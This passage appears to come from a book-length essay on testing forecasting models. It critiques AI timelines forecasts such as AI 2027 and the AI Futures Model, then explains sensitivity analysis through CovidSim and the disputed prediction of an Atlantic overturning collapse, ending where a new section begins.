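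The timelines model that accompanied the story forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

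They gave about 40 per cent of the probability to a constant doubling time and about 40 per cent to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

The total never exceeds T/α, however large n becomes. If T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The table uses this formula and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

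| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Months needed if doubling time is constant | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic shifts the forecast by more than two years with a constant doubling time, but by eight months with the faster curve. On that curve, even an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work would become a superhuman coder within four years, so it gives an early date almost regardless of the data.

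### What the critique found

The physicist who writes as titotal (2025) worked through the code and pointed out this infinity in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique accepts that an approximation can be useful for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. But it needs evidence that it holds for those years, and the forecasters' write-up offered little. Most of the write-up's arguments were about why progress might be faster than exponential in general, and many different curves fit that description. The forecasters also gave α no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential inputs.

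When titotal fitted the faster of two curves to METR's data, the best value of α was about 8.4 per cent and the horizon became infinite before 2030. The other curve had the same number of adjustable parameters and fitted the data about equally well, but it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. METR had only 11 data points, too few to distinguish between the two.

The model then added a further speedup, because better AI would help researchers build the next AI. It set this multiplier at about 1.1 for 2025 and let it rise. Extending the same equation back to 2022 gives a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI made research well over 50 per cent faster in three years. Jurkovic estimated the effect at 3 to 30 per cent.

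The project's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", had a different fault. According to its write-up, the method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to find when AI would match the best human. But the code never used the curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80 per cent range. The team had varied the curve's assumed maximum score from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that this made little difference. But the target score was 1.5, so the curve would eventually reach it at every value the team tried. Gomes's group made the same kind of mistake with COVID-19 when it tested too narrow a range for the fading of restrictions.

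A chart in the scenario also showed a smooth curve running through METR's data, and people used it to judge whether new AI systems were on track. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. He later ran the model for comparison and agreed that the chart did not represent its results.

### The "least bad" model

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and promised several corrections. He acknowledged that the model was imperfect but defended it as the "least bad" timelines model available, and said that publishing it let readers see the reasoning behind the dates.

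I would be wrong to treat this as a choice between a model and no model, since

 a forecaster without this one could still have drawn a plain exponential through METR's data with wide error bars, as METR did. The critique's main complaint was that a model with many parameters and few data points can return the answer its makers already had in mind. The order of events gives that some support. The team had formed its views and nearly finished the scenario before METR released the time-horizon data, so the time-horizon method was a check on the date more than a source of it.

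Lifland's argument about transparency is the stronger half of the defence, because critics can check 300 lines of code for bugs, which they cannot do with a hunch. He also departed from the model's forecast, putting his median date for the superhuman coder at 2030 when the model's was December 2028.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced the whole thing with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

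The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, which exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, and the forecaster chooses which horizon counts as full coding automation. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers' skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, called research taste. In the last stage AI does all the research, and the model tracks how fast AI improves itself.

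That final stage has a threshold much like r = 1. If AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. With Lifland's settings, this happened in 38 per cent of runs. In the median run, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the one before, whereas in the model published with *AI 2027* each took about 30 per cent less time.

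The model has 33 parameters, but a few do most of the work:

| Input | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last | Date of the Automated Coder, from 2028 to 2049 |
| Current doubling time | With constant doublings, Kokotajlo's settings gave 2034; a doubling time of four months gave 2030 |
| Horizon that counts as full coding automation | Kokotajlo's estimate fell from three years of work to one within a few months |
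| Speed at which research taste improves | Whether the last stage accelerates |

The range in the top row comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa, and concerns the same assumption that caused problems in the 2025 model. The project now treats that assumption as uncertain, which is an improvement, but a parameter that the data barely constrain still changes the result by 21 years, which is a very wide gap.

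### A simpler model as a check

Kwa's February 2026 note tests whether the conclusion holds in a much simpler model, which has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste.

In the model, research output is human labour multiplied by computing power, with diminishing returns to each. Software improves in proportion to research output, but improvements get harder as software gets better. The share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 per cent without reaching it. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour.

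The median run reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032. That date was most sensitive to how quickly improvements get harder and how much effective compute has to grow to automate more tasks. Kwa assumed that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation, not in the note, shows how much the model's date depends on that range. Suppose that AI could do half the tasks (the top of Kwa's range) in January 2026, and that effective compute keeps growing at his starting rate of 13-fold a year. AI then reaches 99 per cent in September 2028 at the fast end of the range, in early 2031 in the middle and in mid-2033 at the slow end. This calculation leaves out the feedback from AI to research. The model's date therefore comes mostly from a trend line and an S-curve, which makes it easy to understand and dispute.

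METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's simpler model does show that the forecast of the early 2030s did not depend on time horizons or on doublings that get easier. It is a weaker test of the assumptions the two models share. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, took his parameters from other timelines models and "asking around", and matched his forecast of computing power after 2030 to the AI Futures Project's. If effective compute is a poor guide to how much research AI can do, both models are wrong. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years, but AI did too little research before 2025 to allow it.

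### Five forecasts in twenty months

The project's dates have moved both earlier and later. The dates in the table refer to different milestones. The superhuman coder is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder, and the Superhuman AI Researcher comes after both.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for general AI) | 2030 | |
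| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | New equations |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster measured progress |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's | New methods, little change |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Evidence from inside Anthropic |

The December 2025 delay in the forecast came mostly from changes to the model and its assumptions rather than from events. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for full coding automation moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The delay is a little over three years if the comparison is with the old model's constant doubling time. In the project's own breakdown, about two of the five years came from changes in how it modelled AI speeding up research before AI can do all the coding. The old model had accidentally left out diminishing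 returns, and a bug had inflated the early speed-up. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, one from slower projected growth in chips and staff, and one from revised parameters. Disappointing measurements of time horizons accounted for about seven months of that last year.

In April 2026, by contrast, the forecast shifted mainly because of new data and a changed judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed the equations. They added newly tested AI systems and a revised METR data set, and cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that change alone accounts for about six months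 of the forecast's shift of roughly a year and a half.

By August the AI Futures Project had lost some faith in time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation, so it added forecasts based on company revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple uplift version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which means uplift reaches 20 in spring 2028. If the starting uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered possible, the date would be spring 2030.

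All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede in the update that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The uplift figures are also shaky. They rely on staff surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median for heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report and judged that it provided little evidence because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of estimating such effects.

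### The surprise of November 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

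To get a new date from the old model, the team kept only the runs that matched the new speed-up, and their median was February 2027. This is a sensible way to use an ensemble when the equations are sound, but the team was relying on rare runs of a model it believed had gone wrong, without a firm conclusion about why. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations, most of them from Anthropic's data, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

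Kwa's model would also have missed the speed-up. With every input in the middle of its range, the model predicts that AI can do about 56 per cent of research tasks by November 2026, which makes software research only about 20 per cent faster. Even with the largest effect of labour that the model allows, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to do 78 per cent of tasks. The two models agreed in February and were both too slow by autumn, which is unsurprising because they have a common origin.

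The measurement is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI caused 80 per cent of it, the AI-driven speed-up would be between 1.2 and 2.5, and a figure near the bottom of that range would barely have contradicted the old forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate of 1.9 comes from a benchmark index, and alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how well the rest supports the conclusion.

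People with similar information disagreed beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was unsurprised by the result, but notes that METR's own team had not expected it and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Data from public models alone could support the view that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with data from Anthropic's unreleased models.

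How accurate the AI 2027 scenario appears depends on the measure used. In the project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while estimated uplift was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. A reply there noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

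### Measuring automation directly

Both models need an estimate of how much research AI can already do, and companies have begun to publish figures. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

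These figures allow a rough test of Kwa's S-curve. In his model, the odds that AI can do a task, meaning the share it can do divided by the share it cannot, grow by the same factor each month. Over seven months, they should grow about 1.7-fold at the middle of his range and 2.7-fold at the fastest setting. OpenAI's odds grew 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If OpenAI's tasks were typical of research, automation would be running ahead of the model's fastest case.

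The tasks given to agents are probably not typical, because researchers choose what to hand over, and they may hand over different work as agents improve. The average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In Kwa's model, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else, so that failure rate may matter more than the average.

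At Anthropic, the share of work that AI does under only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, which multiplied the odds by about 35. No single setting of the S-curve fits both companies' numbers, and the choice of setting could move the forecast date by years.

In September OpenAI had warned, in a report on the same subject, that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

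Better data may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Kokotajlo had raised this concern in December 2025. As time horizons lengthen, measuring them requires longer test tasks and people who spend weeks or months completing them for comparison. Kokotajlo expected METR to have more or less given up on these measurements by 2027, when the forecasts would need the data most.

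## Checks that can expose a weak model

Critics found the weak points in the AI forecasts, and in the low herd immunity estimates of 2020, by changing an assumption and running the model again. Modellers can do this in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and which faults they reveal. The easiest is to change one number. More computing cannot settle the hardest question, which is whether the equations describe the right system.

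### One input at a time

Many modellers set every input to its best guess, then move one to the bottom and then the top of its range and note how much the result changes. They reset that input before testing the next one. The test is easy to interpret because only one input changes at a time.

Wunderling and colleagues' cascade model is a simple example of what this test misses. Once Greenland has tipped, it adds about 2 × d × s/10 to the pressure on the Atlantic overturning, where d is the interaction strength (between 0 and 1) and s is the link strength (between 1 and 10). If this amount exceeds 0.385, the overturning tips without any warming.

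With both inputs in the middle of their ranges, the push is 0.55. Moving d alone takes it from 0 to 1.1, and moving s alone takes it from 0.1 to 1. A modeller who varied only one input at a time would report a largest push of 1.1, but the push is 2 when both inputs are at the top. The effect of s depends on the value of d, which modellers call an interaction. If d is 0.5, the overturning tips without warming for any s above 3.85, but if d is 0.1, no value of s is enough.

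The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, picture the possible combinations of inputs as points in a box. Tests that move one input at a time trace a cross through the middle and never reach the corners. With three inputs, all the tested points lie within a sphere that fills about half of the box. With ten inputs, the sphere fills only 0.25 per cent. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 per cent failed to explore the box properly.

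The one-at-a-time test can still show that a conclusion is fragile. Fox and colleagues used it to show this for the low herd immunity thresholds. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a conclusion is robust, because the modeller may have tried too narrow a range, as Gomes's group did. The test can also show which results don't depend on an input. For example, the share of cascade runs with some tipping is 61 per cent at every cap on d.

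### All the inputs at once

In a global sensitivity analysis, the modeller runs a Monte Carlo ensemble in which all the inputs vary together, and works out how much of the spread in the results each input accounts for. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. An input's variance share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value:

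share of x = V(E(y|x)) / V(y)

Here y is the result, E(y|x) is its average when x is fixed and everything else varies, and V is the variance.

The Greenland example has only two inputs, so we can calculate the shares by hand. If d and s are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their ranges, the variance of the push is 0.191. For a given d, the average push over all values of s is 1.1d, which has a variance of 0.101 as d varies, so the share of d is 53 per cent. For a given s, the average push is s/10, which has a variance of 0.068, so the share of s is 35 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because the model multiplies them.

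Analysts often report a total share as well, which *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) defines as an input's own share plus the shares of every interaction that includes it. The total shares are 65 per cent for d and 47 per cent for s. They add up to more than 100 because both include the interaction. If someone could measure only one of the two inputs, it should be d.

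These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the equation. If scientists learned that d lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its share would drop from 53 to about 6 per cent, and the share of s would rise to 93. A modeller who sets too narrow a range for an input will therefore find that it hardly matters, and a global analysis will not reveal the mistake.

In the 2017 preprint of their paper, Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers avoid global analysis partly because an honest range of results can be inconveniently wide. A client may not want a cost-benefit analysis whose results run from large losses to large gains, so the analyst may adjust the input ranges until the output looks better. When a model will inform policy, Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input uncertainties. Modellers may also avoid global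 analysis because models tend to crash when many inputs change together, though this is also useful because a global analysis nearly always turns up errors in the code.

### The test of CovidSim

CovidSim, the model behind Imperial College London's Report 9 of March 2020, simulates individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the community. It has 940 inputs. In 2021 computer scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a global sensitivity analysis of it.

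The team could not test all 940 inputs together, since trying even two values for each of 19 inputs, in every combination, would take 524,288 runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, they chose 60 inputs to vary. Many of the others, such as numerous vaccination settings, played no part in simulating COVID-19 at the time. The team then ran three exploratory analyses, on the inputs for interventions, disease and geography. Their method samples every input coarsely, then adds runs only where the results change a lot. This narrowed the 60 inputs to 19.

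The final analysis used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and the closure of schools and universities. In the stricter scenario, distancing and closures began when weekly admissions to intensive care passed 60 and ended when they fell below 15. In the looser one, the triggers were 400 and 300, and R0 was 2.6 instead of 2.4.

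Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the strict scenario and two thirds in the loose one. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before case isolation began, and the effect of social distancing on contacts. Interactions between inputs accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the variance in the strict scenario and 10 per cent in the loose one, and a test that varied one input at a time would have missed them.

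The team also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty. They divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean so that inputs and results could be compared. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the strict scenario and 0.39 in the loose one, or about three times and twice the input average.

Some amplification of input errors is unavoidable in a model of exponential growth. If infections grow 20-fold at a steady rate, a 1 per cent error in the growth rate causes an error of about 3 per cent in the number of infections. The factor of three doesn't mean the code is bad, but it does make a single run look more precise than it is. The average prediction for the strict scenario was almost double the 8,700 deaths in Report 9, and the results allowed for totals five or six times the Report 9 figure. In the loose scenario, a single run with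 the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but some runs with other plausible inputs reached that total in under 200 days.

Even this wide spread did not match events. The strict scenario clearly underpredicted British deaths, the loose one did better but still fitted poorly, and the epidemic started too slowly in both. The Imperial modellers had not claimed that their settings would match the coming months. The team that varied the inputs concluded that doing so is not enough, because the scenario and the model's structure are uncertain too. Their method had exposed false precision, but they needed real data to see that the model was also inaccurate.

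### Changing the equations: the date of an ocean collapse

All the CovidSim runs used the same underlying rules. A modeller has to change such rules to find out how much a result depends on them. A good recent example concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) predicted that it would collapse around the middle of this century.

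Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used the surface temperature of a region of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They assumed that the record follows a fold equation with random noise, and that the outside pressure was constant until some year and has risen linearly towards the fold since.

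As a system approaches a fold, the pull back to its resting state weakens, so random disturbances push it further and last longer. In the Ditlevsens' equation, the variance of the record is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the fold. If the variance has doubled, the system has gone three quarters of the way. Two estimates of the distance are enough to extend a line to the date when it reaches zero.

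In the best fit, the pressure starts to rise in 1924 and reaches the fold in 2057. A second method, which fits the equation directly to the whole record, gives 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows that the estimated collapse date is sensitive to the rise in variance. The fitted values imply that in the most recent 50-year window, centred on 1995, the variance was 46 per cent above its starting level. If the true rise were 20 per cent, the same arithmetic would give a collapse in 2156. A 10 per cent rise would give 2333, and no rise would give no collapse date.

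Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that part of the rise in variance is an artefact. Early temperature measurements were sparse, and the method used to fill the gaps pulls missing values towards the average. This makes the early decades look calmer than they were, so the variance appears to grow as measurements become more plentiful.

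When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' second method to another widely used temperature record, the predicted collapse date moved from this century to the 3000s. Trying other indices of the overturning's strength as well extended the dates beyond the year 4700. A third record comes in 200 versions that represent its uncertainty, and for some indices almost a quarter of these versions gave no collapse.

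They also tested the Ditlevsens' method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. One of their models has a single resting state and so cannot tip. They gave it a drifting average and random disturbances that lasted longer over time, which can happen in nature for reasons unrelated to a fold. The Ditlevsens' method gave a collapse date for all 10,000 simulated series. A simpler method, which extends the trend in how long disturbances last, gave one for about three quarters of them, and another, which allows for changes in the noise, did so for about half. In the 2023 preprint, which used 1,000 series from each of four models on a realistic calendar, about a fifth of the false dates were already in the past and the rest fell before 2200.

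The method produces false alarms because the equation it fits includes an assumed fold and an assumed pressure moving towards it. Any suitable change in the noise therefore counts as an approach to the fold.

The method also gave dates that were too early for systems that can tip. This happened with a fold model when the memory of its disturbances lengthened over time, and with a two-variable model of the overturning, even though that model has a fold too. The assumption that the pressure rises steadily is also doubtful. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has increased roughly in a straight line, but among the standard scenarios it would continue to do so only in the most extreme, in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly.

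The Ditlevsens had themselves compared the leftover noise in the record with what their equation predicts and found a good match. But in the preprint, Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that data from the other models, including the one that cannot tip, passed this check about as well. The 95 per cent range covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the equation were correct, because the Ditlevsens calculated it by simulating their fitted equation 1,000 times and estimating the date again each time.

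They also tested the index by subtracting the global average once or three times instead of twice. Subtracting it three times hardly changed the date, but subtracting it once moved the date to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because that best matched more direct estimates of the current between 1957 and 2004. They acknowledged that their result assumes the model is approximately correct, and that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work.

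Their best argument for the equation is that it fits the results of several ocean and climate models surprisingly well when researchers slowly add fresh water, even far from the fold. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that the mathematics guarantees the resemblance only very close to the fold, while the method relies on it for the whole record. Klose and colleagues' defence of simple equations has the same limit. It justifies using a fold equation to show how a system behaves near its threshold, but not to measure how far away the threshold is.

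A detailed climate model offers a fairer test, because researchers can make its overturning circulation collapse and then check whether a method would have predicted the date. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated such a collapse and found that statistical warning signs depended on which years they analysed. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that the Ditlevsens' method gave inaccurate dates for most 150-year stretches of this simulation, which are about as long as the real record.

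The claim that the overturning is losing stability holds up better than the predicted tipping date. Ben-Yami and colleagues say that the weakening of the overturning's pull back to its resting state remains statistically significant when they include the uncertainty in the temperature records, but the same uncertainty makes the date range from 2050 to never. Van Westen and colleagues propose a warning sign based on physics instead of statistics, the amount of fresh water that the overturning carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Based on estimates of the ocean's present state, they think the current is on its way to tipping, but they don't give a date.

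Later studies disagree on whether the evidence points towards a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a slower northward drift since 1993, which they treat as indirect evidence that the overturning is weakening. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also supports the warning. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the overturning has weakened so far, and *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* cites newly identified mechanisms that should stabilise it.

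Direct measurements will take time to help. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of data from the instruments in place since 2004. Detection would then come between 2033 and 2071, a period that includes the Ditlevsens' central dates.

### Agreement between models

The Ditlevsens used two methods, which they described as independent, to check that their result was robust. The methods gave similar dates, 2057 and 2065, but both use the same temperature record and the same fold equation, so they would agree even if the record were misleading or the ocean had no fold.

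In 1966, the ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on any particular simplification. For example, Levins used models with different mathematics to derive the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions.

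Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, a biologist and a philosopher, objected in 1993 that agreement between models alone proves little. If we know one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. But modellers usually know all their models are false, and it is unclear why agreement between false models should count as evidence. The shared result may come from something the models have in common rather than from the system they represent.

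The word "independent" matters in Levins's phrase because models that share a mistaken assumption can all agree on a false result. Suppose a result is as likely to be true as false, and each of three models is certain to produce it if it is true and has a 30 per cent chance of producing it by mistake if it is false. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three models make one is 2.7 per cent, so their agreement raises our confidence in the result from 50 to 97 per cent. If the mistakes all come from one shared assumption, the models make them together, and our confidence rises only to 77 per cent, the same as after one model.

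In a reply to Orzack and Sober, Levins separated the part that all the models share from the parts that differ. If the models agree, the result does not depend on which of the differing parts a modeller chooses, provided the choices cover the realistic alternatives. Support for the shared part has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments. This seems right. It means the test establishes less, but it also makes the test more useful, because a modeller can list what the models share and look for separate evidence about each item.

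The epidemic models of Britton and colleagues and Montalbán and colleagues represented the variation between people in different ways and got almost the same threshold, so that choice doesn't matter. But because both assume that sociable people stay sociable, comparing them could not reveal the temporary pause that Tkachenko and colleagues found without that assumption. METR's simplified model was likewise a weak check on the AI Futures Model because the two share assumptions.

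The most informative comparison is between models that differ on the assumption most likely to be wrong. Running a dozen more networks of fold equations would provide little evidence about whether the Amazon has a fold. A single model in which meltwater affects the ocean only while the ice is melting, as in the work of Ritchie and colleagues, is a better test of whether the usual coupling can be trusted.

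### Model-land and the hawkmoth effect

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) deals with the errors that remain after all these tests. Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect. People are in model-land when they treat the share of runs with some outcome as the real probability of that outcome. They are then assuming, usually without noticing, that there is no chance of a "Big Surprise", an event that the model cannot produce.

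Thompson and Smith doubt that adding more models solves the problem. A modeller can sample plausible starting conditions because they are a finite list of numbers, but the possible equations can't be listed this way, and nobody knows how to draw a fair sample from them. Thompson and Smith therefore see no clear reason to treat the spread of a group of imperfect models as a probability distribution.

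They describe two ways out, the better of which is to repeatedly test the model's predictions against data its makers have not seen and record how accurate they are. This works for what they call weather-like problems, where the outcome is known soon enough to learn from it. They advised a network of aid organisations that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. For heatwaves in Pakistan, forecasts several days ahead were reliable enough to act on. When a forecast contains no useful information, they would tell decision makers to ignore it and decide on other grounds, even if it is the best available.

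For climate-like problems, where the outcome is known too late to test the model against it, experts can judge how far to trust the model, informed by how well it reproduces the past. For example, climate models gave a 90 per cent range for the global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That raises the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 to about 33 per cent, a larger change than much of the statistical work on the models is likely to produce. However, experts can overlook the same things the models leave out, as Lam and Majszak feared for tipping points.

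Epidemic models and AI forecasts, like weather forecasts, can be checked against events sooner than ice sheet models can. The second waves of autumn 2020 tested the lowest herd immunity estimates within months, and the speed-up that METR measured in late 2026 did the same for the AI Futures Project's model. Both tests were possible without first settling the argument about the equations.

Thompson and Smith also make the stronger claim that small errors in a model's equations can make even a carefully built probability forecast wildly wrong. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions grows until it changes the outcome. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to make predictions useful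 for decisions.

A short calculation shows how a small error in a model's rule can ruin its forecasts. Two sequences start at x = 0.3. The first repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. The second uses 4x(1 − x)(1 − 0.001x), which changes each step by at most a tenth of a per cent. After five steps the sequences are at 0.088 and 0.097, but after ten they are at 0.04 and 0.42. When the error is in the starting point, as in the butterfly effect, a forecaster can run many slightly different starting points and report the spread. That does not work here, because every run would use the wrong rule.

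The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reject the claim, which they think would undermine much of climate science if it were true. Its defenders rely partly on mathematical results about structural stability, the property that small changes to a system's equations leave the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Many systems lack this property, but a change of pattern can be small or slow to appear, so this does not by itself show that forecasts will go badly wrong within any given time. Winsberg and colleagues also argue that the example in *Laplace's Demon* does not show what it is meant to, and that nothing like a hawkmoth effect threatens weather forecasts. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and maintain that structural error places limits in principle on probability forecasts from structurally unstable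 models.

Weather forecasters use imperfect equations for a chaotic system and still predict it well for several days, so the practical question is how long a given model stays useful. Thompson and Smith also recommend measuring this, so the two sides may be closer than their papers' titles suggest.

The dispute matters less for toy models. The fold equation, the SIR model and the basic takeoff equation are not chaotic, and small changes to them have small effects. For instance, adding a term of 0.01x² to the fold equation moves its threshold from 0.385 to 0.382. The danger in a toy model comes from large omissions, such as the rate at which Greenland melts or the chips that AI experiments need. Finding these omissions doesn't require a theorem about chaos, but it does require enough knowledge of the real system to notice what is missing.

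| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one input at a time | A conclusion that depends on one uncertain number | Interactions; ranges that are too narrow |
| Change all inputs together | Interactions; false precision | Ranges that are too narrow; wrong equations |
| Change the equations, or use simulated data with a known answer | Results that the equations guarantee; false alarms | Errors common to every version tried |
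| Compare separately built models | Results that come from one model's simplifications | Shared assumptions |
| Predict new data | Any error large enough to spoil the forecast | Errors that appear only in new conditions |
| Ask experts how far to trust the model | Known omissions | Surprises that nobody has thought of |

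## Cases where models misled governments

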